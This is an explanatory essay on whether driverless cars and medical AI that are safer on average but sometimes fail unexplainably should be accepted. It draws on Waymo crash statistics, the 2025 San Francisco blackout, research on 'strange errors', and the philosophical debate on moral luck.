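# Accepting AI systems that are safer than people but fail in unexplained ways

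## The argument for accepting the safer machine

Artificial intelligence now does work in which mistakes can injure people, such as driving taxis and helping doctors read scans. In some of this work, AI systems have better measured results over many uses than the people they replace. But even these systems sometimes fail, and a few of their failures surprise everyone, have no cause that anyone can find, or look unlike anything a careful person would do. Regulators, companies and users have to decide whether to accept such a system, meaning to let it take over from people. The dispute is over whether a better average is enough to justify acceptance, or whether unexplained failures count against a system beyond the harm they do. Most of the evidence comes from driving, where AI systems have the longest record.

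### A power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the city, had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also sent remote staff a request to confirm that it could go. Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a statement posted three days later, that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests had caused a backlog, and cars stood in the road until someone answered.

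Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon and hospital executive, opens *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (2026), an essay in the magazine Noema, with that evening. No car crashed, he writes, and no one was injured. On an average day about 115 Americans die in crashes with human drivers. The stalled cars made the news and the deaths did not. Slotkin calls this a double standard: people insist on flawless machines and put up with human carnage, and the delay in adopting safer cars kills people. (His daily figure is a little high for recent years. The official counts that Defant (2026), in *Driverless Cars and Human Error*, gives are 39,254 deaths in 2024 and an estimated 36,640 in 2025, which is nearer 100 a day. His point survives the correction.)

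Slotkin leaves out the worst of the evening. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the county transportation authority's (SFCTA) summary of a hearing city supervisors held in March 2026, reports that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled. At least three got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. A 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with the company's hotline for first responders, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). A comment from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, adds that some of the stalled cars were blocking others. Neither account of the hearing mentions anyone hurt by the delays, so Slotkin may well be right that no one was injured. But a count of crashes would not include harm caused by delays, such as the death of a patient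 in a late ambulance.

Slotkin had made the case more bluntly before. In a New York Times piece quoted in Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers*, he compared driverless cars to a drug trial that doctors stop early because the treatment works so well that keeping anyone on a placebo would be unethical. In an interview carried by New Hampshire Public Radio (2025), he likened road deaths to losing a planeload of people every day. Schneier remarks that the Times piece sounds as if Waymo had paid for it. Slotkin also co-founded a healthcare venture firm, according to Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue* (2026). Such suspicions are a reason to check the figures, but they don't affect the reasoning. The doctors' letter that Axios describes gives conditional backing, calling for deployment where the data support it and for stricter federal reporting rules for every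 operator.

### Four premises

Slotkin writes for the general public and does not set his reasoning out in steps. Put in order, the argument for acceptance runs like this:

1. The system causes less harm than the people it replaces.
2. It will go on doing so once deployed.
3. People may use a system that causes less harm unless someone has a stronger complaint against it than against the human alternative.
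4. That its failures are unexplained gives no one such a complaint.

If all four hold, and no one has a stronger complaint on other grounds, using the system is permissible. Slotkin went further when he spoke earlier of a public health "imperative", which implies that society has a duty to switch. To support that claim, he would need another premise about when the less harmful option becomes obligatory.

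Whether the system causes less harm than people is a matter of measurement. Slotkin cites Waymo's own figures, which show that over more than 220 million miles its cars had 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers on the same roads. Much depends on the human performance used as the benchmark.

Whether the system will go on causing less harm is a prediction, and the power cut shows how such a prediction can go wrong. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests as an early precaution and that they had worked in smaller outages. In the large outage, they brought a larger fleet to a standstill. By the March hearing, the company had about 3,000 cars across the country and 70 remote operators, according to KQED. Slotkin says the great public health benefit depends on the results holding up as fleets grow. The software also keeps changing. In June 2026, he notes,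 Waymo recalled the software on all its vehicles after several drove into stretches of highway closed for construction. After such a fix, the cars run software that differs somewhat from the software behind their safety record. The surprises have also continued. KQED (2026) later reported a "traffic meltdown" involving Waymo cars on the Fourth of July, and a letter in which the mayor asked the state to require proof that driverless cars can cope with large crowds and unusual traffic.

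The premise about complaints is comparative because an absolute right not to be put at risk by others would be too strict. If everyone had such a right, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) points out, no one could drive a car in a town where anyone else lived. Requiring everybody's actual consent would do no better, because every resident would have a veto. Some risks must therefore be permissible, and the entry suggests that this is partly because people exchange them. One person may endanger a neighbour by driving, and the neighbour may do the same in return. A pedestrian who objects to driverless cars already lives with human drivers, so under the premise, her objection to the machine counts only to the extent that it is stronger than her objection to them. It is less clear whether a company's fleet fits this pattern of exchange, because its cars put pedestrians at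 risk and no pedestrian puts the company at a similar risk.

Slotkin mostly assumes the remaining claim, that unexplained failures give no one a stronger complaint. He comes closest to discussing it when he writes about forgiveness. He says forgiveness needs someone who could have acted differently, but after a machine's error there is often no such person, and people are left with something like an opaque fate. He thinks this partly explains why good safety data have not won the public's trust. He recommends that operators report crashes per mile, admit mistakes and explain them. He quotes Trent Victor, Waymo's director of safety science, who calls the gap between how the blackout looked and how safe it was "an interpretation problem". Slotkin himself compares the situation to that of hospital patients who notice a used bandage on the floor and trust the hospital less, even though they know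 the bandage will not hurt them.

The comparison fits a car that stops for no visible reason and then drives on, but it fits less well when the failure does harm. When a car kills someone, a relative who wants to know why is not misreading a harmless sign. Anyone who claims that the lack of an explanation adds nothing to her complaint has to argue for it.

### Expected harm, outcome and fault

To say that one system causes less harm than another, one needs a way of adding up harms that may or may not happen. The usual one is expected harm, the sum of the possible harms, each multiplied by its probability:

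expected harm = (probability of harm 1 × severity of harm 1) + (probability of harm 2 × severity of harm 2) + …

If severity means the number of deaths, a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing one person comes to 0.001 expected deaths. A 1 in 100,000 chance of killing fifty people comes to 0.0005, so the second risk is better by this measure. Some people would still prefer the first because they especially want to avoid disasters, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this among the standard criticisms of relying on expected value alone. Another criticism is that the total does not depend on who bears the risk. A 90% chance of death for one person (0.9 expected deaths) counts as better than a 1% chance for each of a hundred people (1.0), although many would call it unfair to put one person in so much danger. The worry about disasters is somewhat relevant to machine fleets, since every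 car in a fleet may share the same flaw. The argument for acceptance can partly accommodate both criticisms, because it allows people to object to more than the total expected deaths.

Expected harm is a judgement made beforehand. Judging by outcome means looking at what actually happened, and the two can disagree. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, someone decides not to reinforce a bridge before a very heavy transport crosses it, although the chance of collapse is 50%. The bridge holds. By its outcome the decision was right, and hardly anyone would want that person in charge of another bridge. (How far luck of this kind should affect blame is the problem philosophers call moral luck.)

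Judging by fault means asking whether whoever acted intended the harm, knew that it would probably happen, or negligently failed to take precautions. The encyclopedia compares dropping a brick on a person from a high building with dropping a brick without first checking that nobody is below. The injury may be the same, and a calculation of probabilities does not obviously capture the moral difference. One can extend the example to a brick that works loose from a wall that a competent inspector passed the week before. The person below has the same injury, but nobody is to blame for it.

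A crash in San Francisco in October 2023, which Slotkin also recounts, shows that the outcome of a crash and the fault for it are separate questions. A hit-and-run driver struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car ran her over. Its sensors did not detect her underneath, and it pulled over, as it was programmed to do after a collision, dragging her about 20 feet. Slotkin holds that the first impact was not the company's fault but that what followed was. Cruise then left the dragging out of its report to federal regulators, and the Justice Department charged it with providing a false record. One woman was injured, but several parties were at fault in different ways: the driver fled, engineers failed to provide for a person under the car, and Cruise gave regulators an incomplete account.

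On the ordinary view, software cannot be at fault, because it neither intends harm nor neglects a duty. Any fault for a machine's failure lies with the people who built, ran or approved it. Whether they are at fault depends heavily on what they could have known.

### What "unexplained" can mean

People call a failure unexplained in three different situations, and the complaint a victim might have is not the same in each.

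Sometimes people call a failure unexplained when they mean that nobody foresaw it. The power cut is a mild case. Waymo had planned for dark signals but not for so many at once. Within three days it had an explanation that anyone can follow: the cars were waiting for permission, and too few people were available to give it. Failing to foresee a problem does not excuse much. A company that has watched its cars handle small outages can ask what would happen in a big one. If it should have asked and did not, the people harmed as a result can complain of negligence, and their complaint would be just as strong against a careless human operator.

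People sometimes call a failure unexplained when nobody has found the cause afterwards. In a harmless example from January 2026, Slotkin's Waymo stopped behind a construction dumpster and stayed there after the light turned green. It eventually pulled around and drove on, just before a remote agent's voice came on, and he still does not know whether the agent or the car solved the problem. Waymo's engineers may know, so it matters who is missing the explanation. A passenger who has not been told has a complaint about disclosure, which the company could settle with an email. The problem is harder when the engineers have the complete logs and cannot find the cause either.

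And sometimes they mean that the failure has no reason a person would recognise. The philosophers Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), in their paper on trustworthy AI, call this "strange error". They define an error as strange if it results from a change in the input that people would not notice or would think irrelevant, and if people would find it radically wrong once they knew the truth. In the best-known example, researchers altered a clear photograph of a panda in ways the eye can hardly detect, and an image classifier labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence. Such errors also happen with ordinary photographs that no one has altered. Rathkopf and Heinrichs trace them to a difference in what counts as similar for people and for trained networks. People see a hippopotamus as much more like an elephant than a cube, but a network may rank the similarities quite differently. In medicine, they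 suggest, an inscrutable pattern in a scan might lead a system to report meningitis in a patient with a brain tumour.

The panda example also shows that a failure can have a known cause but no recognisable reason. The researchers knew exactly how they had altered the picture, but no one would accept that alteration as a reason for seeing a gibbon.

Strange errors make it hard to assign blame. A person is normally to blame only if they knew the likely consequences, or could have learned of them by taking a step they neglected. Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that no such step exists for any particular strange error, because no theory yet lets anyone predict it. But they hold that anyone, including developers, who knows that strange errors occur in general can be at fault for ignoring that fact or hiding it from patients.

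Rathkopf and Heinrichs doubt that counting errors is enough to decide how far to rely on a machine. Suppose an oncologist is right in 950 cases out of 1,000 and a medical AI is right in 990, and they disagree about whether a patient is eligible for chemotherapy. Going by the count alone, one should follow the AI. Rathkopf and Heinrichs reply that the kind and size of the errors matter too, and that people can safely ignore these with human experts only because they already know roughly how human experts go wrong. But they concede that a rule against strange systems would almost certainly exclude accurate ones in favour of less accurate ones, which is hard to defend where accuracy matters most to patients.

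### An invented city

Real cases seldom keep these things apart, and their figures are always open to argument, so an invented case is easier to reason with. Suppose human drivers in a city of one million people kill 100 people a year, and a fleet of machines doing the same driving would kill 20. Fifteen of those 20 would die in crashes that a careful driver could not have avoided either, such as when a child runs out from between parked cars too close for any vehicle to stop. The other five would die in crashes whose cause the engineers cannot find, even with the logs.

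In this city, the system is assumed to cause less harm than human drivers and to go on doing so, which no real operator can guarantee. If everyone runs the same risk, a resident's yearly chance of dying on the road falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50,000, and the chance of dying in an unexplained failure is 1 in 200,000. The open question is whether the five deaths, or anything else, give anyone a stronger complaint against the fleet than against the human drivers.

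Few people would hesitate to accept the fleet if it were not for the five unexplained deaths. The fleet still saves 80 lives a year, and anyone who would keep it off the streets because of those five deaths has to say why they should outweigh the 80. But the 20 people who die may not be among the 100 who would have died otherwise, and some of them would probably have lived if people had gone on driving. No resident knows beforehand who will die. When the families of the five ask what happened, the operator can show them only the log of the trip and the city's total for the year.

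## What "better than humans on average" measures

The argument for accepting these systems assumes that they cause less harm than the people they replace. In driving, researchers test this by comparing crashes per mile for automated vehicles and human drivers. Waymo describes the comparison as four simple counts, two of crashes and two of miles, but most of the difficulty lies in making those counts comparable.

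### Matching the counts

The miles matter because a growing fleet will have more crashes even if its driving improves. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit research group, notes that American operators must report crashes but not miles. Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage and its competitors don't, so most of what is known about driverless taxi safety is about Waymo, whose record is a poor guide to other companies' safety. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared early driverless services in San Francisco with human ride-hail driving and found that Waymo's crash rate was below the human rate and Cruise's was well above it.

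It is also easy to compare crash rates that count different things. A collision between two cars is one crash but involves two crashed vehicles. American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 2022, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi operator counts each of its own cars that crashes, so its rate should be compared with the human figure of 3.3. Using 1.9 instead makes robotaxis look nearly 1.8 times worse than they are.

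People and companies report different crashes, too. A 2021 federal order required operators to report even trivial contact, such as a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot, though a 2025 amendment raised the threshold. Human drivers leave about half of their crashes and a third of their injury crashes unreported, according to IIHS. A raw comparison would therefore be heavily biased against self-driving cars. To avoid this, Waymo focuses on crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag. It also raises the human count of injury crashes to allow for the 32% that federal researchers estimate are never reported to police, but it doesn't adjust the count of serious-injury crashes.

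Human crash rates vary widely by place. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles on the San Francisco streets it serves and 1.95 in Phoenix. It therefore takes its human rates from the counties where it operates, excludes freeways from both the human and Waymo data, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Crash rates are also higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for time of day because human mileage is available only as an annual average.

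These counts all measure involvement in crashes, regardless of fault. If another driver runs into a Waymo waiting at a red light, it counts as a Waymo crash. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* explains that operators have to report a significant crash even when their car wasn't moving. Counting involvement makes the machine look worse if other people cause most of its crashes. But it can also miss harm the machine contributed to. Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police data would not list such a car either, so a cyclist who swerved around a stopped Waymo and fell would not appear in the comparison.

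### Three serious crashes

Waymo's data page covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, through June 2026, in five metropolitan areas. Compared with average human drivers covering the same distance in the same places, Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, or 55 fewer. The counts behind the percentage follow from those two figures. Let H be the number of crashes expected at the human rate and W the number Waymo had. The reduction before rounding is 94.82%, so:

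H − W = 55

H = 55 / 0.9482 ≈ 58

W ≈ 3

The city figures on the same page are consistent with this, since they fit one such crash in Phoenix, two in San Francisco and none in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta.

The percentage is imprecise because it is based on only three crashes. If crashes happen independently and at a steady rate (the Poisson model, which Waymo also uses), a count of 3 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8 crashes in this many miles. Compared with the 58 expected at the human rate, that is a reduction of 85% to 99%. This interval allows only for chance and treats the 58 as exact. But even if the reduction is only 85%, Waymo would have to have overestimated the human rate more than sixfold for there to be no improvement.

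The figures for injuries of any severity are based on many more events, about 183 crashes compared with 1,024 expected, or 82% fewer. They also depend more on the correction for unreported human crashes. Without it, the expected number would be about 700 and the reduction about 74%. In September 2026 Waymo used the difference of 841 crashes to claim that at least 841 people had avoided injuries. That claim relies on an estimate of how many such crashes average drivers would have had over the same miles, and nobody can identify the people who avoided injury.

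A system that is safer on average could still be worse in one type of crash. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025), a study by Waymo researchers covering 56.7 million miles, reported no statistically significant increase in any of 11 crash types, though the size of the improvement varies. In the current figures, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where average drivers would have had 404. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, where average drivers would have had 169, and these 88 make up nearly half of all Waymo's injury crashes.

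### An outside count

In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (January 2026), David Zipper, a senior fellow at the MIT Mobility Initiative, quotes the engineer Henry Liu, who had seen promising figures from developers but no "unbiased, transparent analysis". Zipper also objects that Waymo's cars drive mostly on slow city streets, are often empty, and get an unknown amount of help from remote staff.

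Six months later IIHS supplied an outside analysis, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), of the crash reports that Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and others had filed with the federal government from 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed duplicates, along with incidents in which the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or no real crash took place, which left 736 crashes. They judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported only 22% of them to the police. Waymo accounted for 89 of the crashes in that 22%, 64 of them with no human supervising. Its driverless cars had covered about 50 million miles, and human drivers in the same places about 222 billion.

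Per mile, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The second figure is very close to Waymo's own. A reduction of 68% means 64 crashes where about 200 were to be expected, and chance alone leaves a range of roughly 59% to 75%. The results by city vary much more:

| City | Police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 (IIHS) | Injury crashes through June 2026 (Waymo) |
|---|---|---|
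| Phoenix | 76% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 71% fewer | 65% fewer |
| San Francisco | 35% fewer | 90% fewer |
| Austin | 4% more | 84% fewer |

The Austin result is probably noise, because Waymo began a limited service there only in 2024 and IIHS warns that the sample was small. The San Francisco result is harder to explain. The two columns count different things, and *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar*, from the transport news site Streetsblog, suggests that the 35% may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes get reported to the police. If people in San Francisco report fewer minor crashes than IIHS assumed a reasonable person would, the human rate comes out too low and Waymo looks worse than it is.

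Other errors could favour Waymo, since operators write the crash reports themselves. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) had a language model classify the same kind of report. The recorded point of contact showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model, using the operators' narratives, identified 7 of them. It also classed many crashes as too minor to report to the police because the narrative left out an injury or an airbag deployment that the operator had entered elsewhere on the form. IIHS used human readers, who may do better, but they can't identify details that are missing from the narratives. Under Jang's criteria, 26.8% of crashes in a sample selected the same way as IIHS's were reportable or possibly so, compared with 21.6% for IIHS. If Waymo's count of 64 rose in proportion, it would be about 79, and the reduction would be 60% instead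 of 68%.

Jang's data also bear on the empty cars. There was no passenger in 52% of the driverless crashes. Among the more severe crashes, 28% of the driverless ones injured someone, against 66% of the human ones, and Jang attributes about 42% of that gap to the empty seats. So the crashes are not as mild as they look. But this is about what happens once there has been a crash, and Waymo has far fewer crashes to begin with. Nor can empty seats explain why its cars injure 93% fewer pedestrians. And the premise is about harm, not driving skill, so a car with nobody in it to hurt is a real advantage. (An empty mile also takes nobody anywhere, and a rate per passenger trip would flatter Waymo less.)

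IIHS did not assign legal fault, but its figures for rear-end crashes are a close proxy. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did, and other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than human-driven ones. Something about how Waymo's cars drive seems to protect them even from other people's mistakes.

### Why deaths are harder to compare

Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths and says it has not driven far enough to make one. Zipper objects that Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries, for which the human data are less complete. Waymo's explanation is sound, though, as the hypothetical case of a fleet that has not killed anyone illustrates.

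Let p be the chance of a fatal crash in any one mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for a very small p is almost exactly e^(−pn). The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which so long a clean record would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

e^(−pn) = 0.05

pn = ln 20 ≈ 3

p ≈ 3/n

A fleet with no deaths in 100 million miles could therefore still have a true rate of 3 per 100 million. The American rate in 2013 was 1.09. Lowering the bound to that rate takes 3 / (1.09 per 100 million), or about 275 million miles without a death. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a much-cited RAND Corporation report, gets its 275 million figure from this calculation. For reported injuries, at 77 per 100 million miles, the same calculation gives only 3.9 million miles.

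The 275 million miles is a minimum, since any real fleet will eventually be in a fatal crash. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet with a death rate 20% below the human one would have to drive 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of showing that it was better. Larger improvements take fewer miles to show, but the formula behind the 11 billion becomes unreliable when deaths are very few, an objection that *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) raises against several such estimates. For an 80% improvement, the formula gives about 177 million miles, which is less than the 275 million needed even with no deaths. Phil Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon whom Zipper interviewed, thinks a clear comparison will be possible at around 2 billion miles.

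Waymo has driven almost 275 million miles, but not without a death. Zipper reports that after about 127 million miles, Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes, although Waymo was not directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman, a safety researcher at Berkeley, told him that this was a higher death rate than that of American drivers, who go about 80 million miles for every death. The arithmetic is correct, but two crashes are too few to support the conclusion. At the average rate, we would expect 1.6 deaths in 127 million miles, and two is compatible with a true rate between about 0.15 and 4.5 times the average. The unit problem also arises again, because the comparison sets fatal crashes involving a Waymo against deaths per mile of all driving. A collision between two cars that kills one person is one death, but it counts as a fatal crash for both cars.

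For now the evidence on deaths is indirect. A fleet with 95% fewer serious crashes probably kills fewer people. Waymo simulated fatal crashes that had happened in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Neither result would reveal a kind of failure that is rare but usually fatal. In the invented city, a quarter of the remaining deaths had no known cause. Three serious crashes are too few to estimate that proportion for Waymo.

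### Which human?

These comparisons use the average driver, and that average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. A machine that only matched it would be "somewhere between drunk and sober", writes the transport researcher Noah Goodall (2021) in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*. He calculated a stricter benchmark from a study that recorded more than 3,500 American drivers over 30 million miles. Counting even unreported bumps, drivers in general crashed 20.2 times per million miles. When they were sober, rested, attentive and cautious, the rate was 13.5, or 33% lower. Almost all of the difference comes from attention. Excluding only drunk driving lowers the rate by half a per cent. Excluding it would matter far more for deaths, since alcohol played a part in 41% of fatal crashes in the figures that Kalra and Paddock cite. In Goodall's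 table, people with a child in the back seat had the lowest crash rate, a third of the average.

Waymo still does better than the stricter benchmark. Taking a third off the 58 serious crashes expected leaves 39, and Waymo's three are 92% fewer than that. The reduction should probably be larger than a third for serious crashes, for the reason just given about alcohol. But even if careful drivers had only a quarter of the average rate, they would have had 14 or 15 serious crashes over Waymo's miles, well above the 8.8 at the top of Waymo's interval. In some of its research, Waymo uses as a standard an imaginary driver who is never impaired and always watching the danger. It can't give a crash rate for such a driver because no one knows how many miles people drive in that state.

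Another objection is that AI drivers should be compared with safer alternatives than a person driving an ordinary car. Newer cars crash less, but using them as the comparison changes little. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles in which its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than the newest ones. Public transport is a stricter comparison. By Goodall's figures, car occupants die at a rate of 0.28 per 100 million miles travelled, and bus passengers at 0.015. For people outside the vehicle, a bus is about twice as deadly per mile as a car, though it also carries many more passengers. Streetsblog calls being safer than humans "an unlivable standard" and would rather cities invested in transit. Zipper suggests speed limiters, traffic cameras and protected bike lanes, which he thinks would save lives sooner and for far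 less money.

They may well be right about what cities should pay for. But the premise compares a system with the people it replaces, and someone who takes a Waymo instead of an Uber has replaced a human driver. The objection is stronger where robotaxis take passengers from buses and trains, or lead people to travel more. In Zipper's example, cars that are 20% safer but increase total driving by 30% would produce 4% more crashes (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). With Waymo's 82% reduction, the fleet would have to drive more than five miles for every human mile it replaced before injuries rose.

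On city streets, Waymo is safer than both average and careful human drivers, as measured by injuries. This has not been shown for deaths or for next year's software. The finding also doesn't extend to freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Waymo, now being tested in Philly, has a safer track record*. California has since barred Waymo's driverless taxis from freeways after incidents that included an attempt to pass a rolling police roadblock, the advocacy group Center for Auto Safety reported in *Autonomously Unsafe?* (2026).

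### Two comparisons in medicine

Medical researchers can avoid many of these corrections by assigning patients at random. In a Swedish trial that Gommers and colleagues published in The Lancet in January 2026, about 106,000 women had their mammograms read either by radiologists using AI or by two radiologists without it. The radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for those without it, and did not raise more false alarms.

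Detecting a cancer does not always prevent harm, however, because some of the tumours that screening finds would never have caused any. Cancers found between screenings are a closer measure of harm because they include those that the radiologists missed. They were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial's 106,000 women were too few to establish whether AI reduces these cancers, just as 271 million miles are too few to settle the question of deaths. The radiologists also stayed in charge, so the trial supports using AI as an aid but provides little evidence about replacing them.

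In a study published in Science in October 2026, Microsoft compared an AI system with generalist physicians on simulated patients. Both asked questions, ordered tests and gave a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83% of the time and the physicians, who had reference materials, were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%. These differences are large, but specialists would be a better benchmark for the very hard cases, because a generalist could refer a real patient to one. The scores also count every wrong diagnosis as one error, whether it would have delayed the patient's recovery by a week or killed them.

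## Moral luck and the judging of results

Anyone who accepts an AI system because of its record on crashes or missed cancers is judging it by results. People often object to judging a person that way, because results depend partly on luck. Suppose two drivers forget to have their brakes checked, and both cars' brakes fail. One car rolls through an empty junction, while the other kills a child. Most Western legal systems would punish the second driver more, and many people would blame that driver more, although the two were equally careless and neither controlled where the child was. If this is unfair to drivers, it may also be unfair to judge machines, or the people who make them, by results.

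### The puzzle

Bernard Williams (1976, reprinted in 1981) and Thomas Nagel (1979) turned such cases into a philosophical problem in two papers, both titled "Moral Luck". The problem is that most people accept the control principle but seem to make judgements that conflict with it. The principle is that people can be morally judged only for what was within their control. It looks obvious in simple cases. If a woman steps on your toes because someone pushed her, you stop blaming her once you know. The principle implies that two people deserve the same judgement if they differ only in ways that neither could control. Anyone who blames one of the two drivers more than the other therefore violates it.

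Nagel thought that judging people only for their choices, and not for the results, would not solve the problem, because luck affects choices too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004), he distinguished four kinds of luck. Resultant luck is luck in how an action turns out, as with the two drivers. Circumstantial luck is luck in the situations a person faces. For example, a German who collaborated with the Nazis might have led a harmless life if his employer had moved him to Argentina in 1929. Constitutive luck is luck in one's character, such as being timid by nature. Causal luck is luck in the earlier events that determine what one does, which is the problem of free will. If luck of any kind rules out judgement, nothing is left to judge. Nagel wrote that the area of genuine agency seems to shrink "to an extensionless point", and he thought that in a sense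 the problem had no solution.

Williams paid more attention to how people feel about harm they have caused. He imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Others feel sorry for the driver, but they also think there is "something special about his relation to this happening", even though he was not at fault. Williams called the driver's feeling agent-regret. Like a bystander, the driver may wish the child had lived, but he also wishes he had acted differently and may want to make amends. Susan Wolf (2001) regards this readiness to take responsibility as a virtue without a name, a little like generosity because it goes beyond what justice requires.

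Williams's other main example is a painter, loosely based on Paul Gauguin, who leaves his family to pursue his art. Williams argued that whether this choice was justified can depend on whether the art succeeds, which the painter cannot know when he leaves. In a 1993 postscript, Williams accepted that the control principle is built into morality. He concluded that morality is not the supreme value, because the answer to the wider question of how to live depends partly on luck. A company that releases a new system before anyone can know how well it will perform is in a somewhat similar position to the painter, since people may call the launch far-sighted or reckless depending on how it turns out.

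### Whether results change blame

Michael Zimmerman (2002) holds that results never change how much a person is to blame. He separates what someone is responsible for from how responsible they are. If two drivers are equally careless and only one kills someone, only that driver is responsible for a death, but both are equally blameworthy. This lets Zimmerman keep the control principle without denying that one driver did something terrible. But he also follows the principle to conclusions few people accept. On his view, someone in Argentina who would have collaborated with the Nazis is as blameworthy as a real collaborator, although there is no act to blame him for. Nathan Hanna (2014) replies with the case of Jenny, who lives in a peaceful utopia and has never developed the traits she would need to resist a tyrant. She would have collaborated too, but it seems wrong to blame her as much as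 someone who did.

David Enoch and Andrei Marmor (2007) also argue against moral luck. Separating blame from punishment helps their case, because punishment can serve other purposes, such as deterrence. A court may have good reasons to punish an unlucky driver more than a lucky one who is equally to blame. In a later paper (2019), Enoch compares moral judgement to judging a basketball coach's choice of who takes the last shot in a tied game. A sensible critic asks how good the choice was given what the coach knew, whether or not the ball went in. Enoch thinks people have a practical reason to judge moral choices the same way, since how well someone acted in their circumstances predicts their future conduct better than a single outcome does.

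Matt Talbert (2024) reaches the same conclusion from cases in which two assassins shoot the same victim. In some cases either bullet alone would have killed the victim, and in others it took both. Theories of causation disagree about which kind of case has the assassins contributing more to the death. Talbert points out that we can decide how blameworthy the assassins are without settling that dispute. He argues that if the size of their contribution makes no difference to blame, the death itself doesn't either.

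Norvin Richards (1986) argues that results matter only as evidence. Observers can rarely see exactly what someone intended or how careful they were, and a bad result is a fallible sign of a bad choice. If observers knew everything about the two drivers, they would have no reason to judge them differently. But the example stipulates that the drivers were equally careless, and some people still feel that one is more to blame. Richards could reply that these people don't fully take in the stipulation and continue to treat the death as evidence of greater carelessness.

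Michael Moore thinks the feeling is correct. People resent those who cause harm more than those who merely risk it, and feel guiltier when they have caused harm themselves. Moore argues that the best explanation for these reactions is that people who cause harm are more blameworthy. He also thinks the control principle misuses the word "control". A gunman who hits what he aimed at was in control of the shot in the ordinary sense, even though he could not have stopped a gust of wind from deflecting the bullet.

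Robert Hartman (2017) defends the same view with an example of three would-be murderers. One sneezes and never pulls the trigger, one fires but a bird intercepts the bullet, and one kills her target. Hartman thinks the one who sneezed is less blameworthy than the one whose bullet hit the bird, although they differ only by luck. He argues by analogy that the one who hit the bird is less blameworthy than the killer. Critics reject the analogy's premise because they think the first two are equally blameworthy.

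Zimmerman's distinction weakens Moore's argument considerably, because differences in guilt and resentment could reflect what people are responsible for rather than how blameworthy they are. Hartman's challenge is harder to answer, since most people accept some circumstantial luck and need a reason not to accept luck in results too. Michael Otsuka (2009) offers a compromise in which luck can never make a blameless person blameworthy, but someone who takes a risk they should have avoided is more to blame if it goes badly than if it goes well. On this view, the driver with the neglected brakes is more to blame for killing the child, and Williams's lorry driver is still not to blame.

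### Seeing both outcomes

The puzzle depends on people judging lucky and unlucky agents differently. Kneer and Machery (2019) tested whether they do in *No luck for moral luck*. Participants read about a mother who leaves her two-year-old son beside a full bath for five minutes while she answers the phone. In one version the boy drowns, and in the other he is still standing where she left him. In one experiment 196 people each read a single version, and in another 95 people read both and rated the two mothers separately.

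| Judgement | Effect of outcome, one version read | Effect of outcome, both versions read | Rated both mothers the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong it was | 0.44 | 0.16 | 89% |
| How blameworthy she was | 0.39 | 0.24 | 87% |
| How impermissible it was | 0.26 (not significant) | 0.06 (not significant) | 96% |
| How much punishment she deserved | 0.79 | 0.47 | 64% |

An effect of 0.39 means that the average blame ratings for the two mothers were 0.39 standard deviations apart. When people read both versions, every effect was smaller, and only punishment still depended heavily on the outcome. The pattern was similar in another experiment, with 320 people and a story about a toymaker who fails to test his paint for lead. In that experiment, 83% rated the lucky and unlucky toymakers equally blameworthy, and 55% gave them equal punishment.

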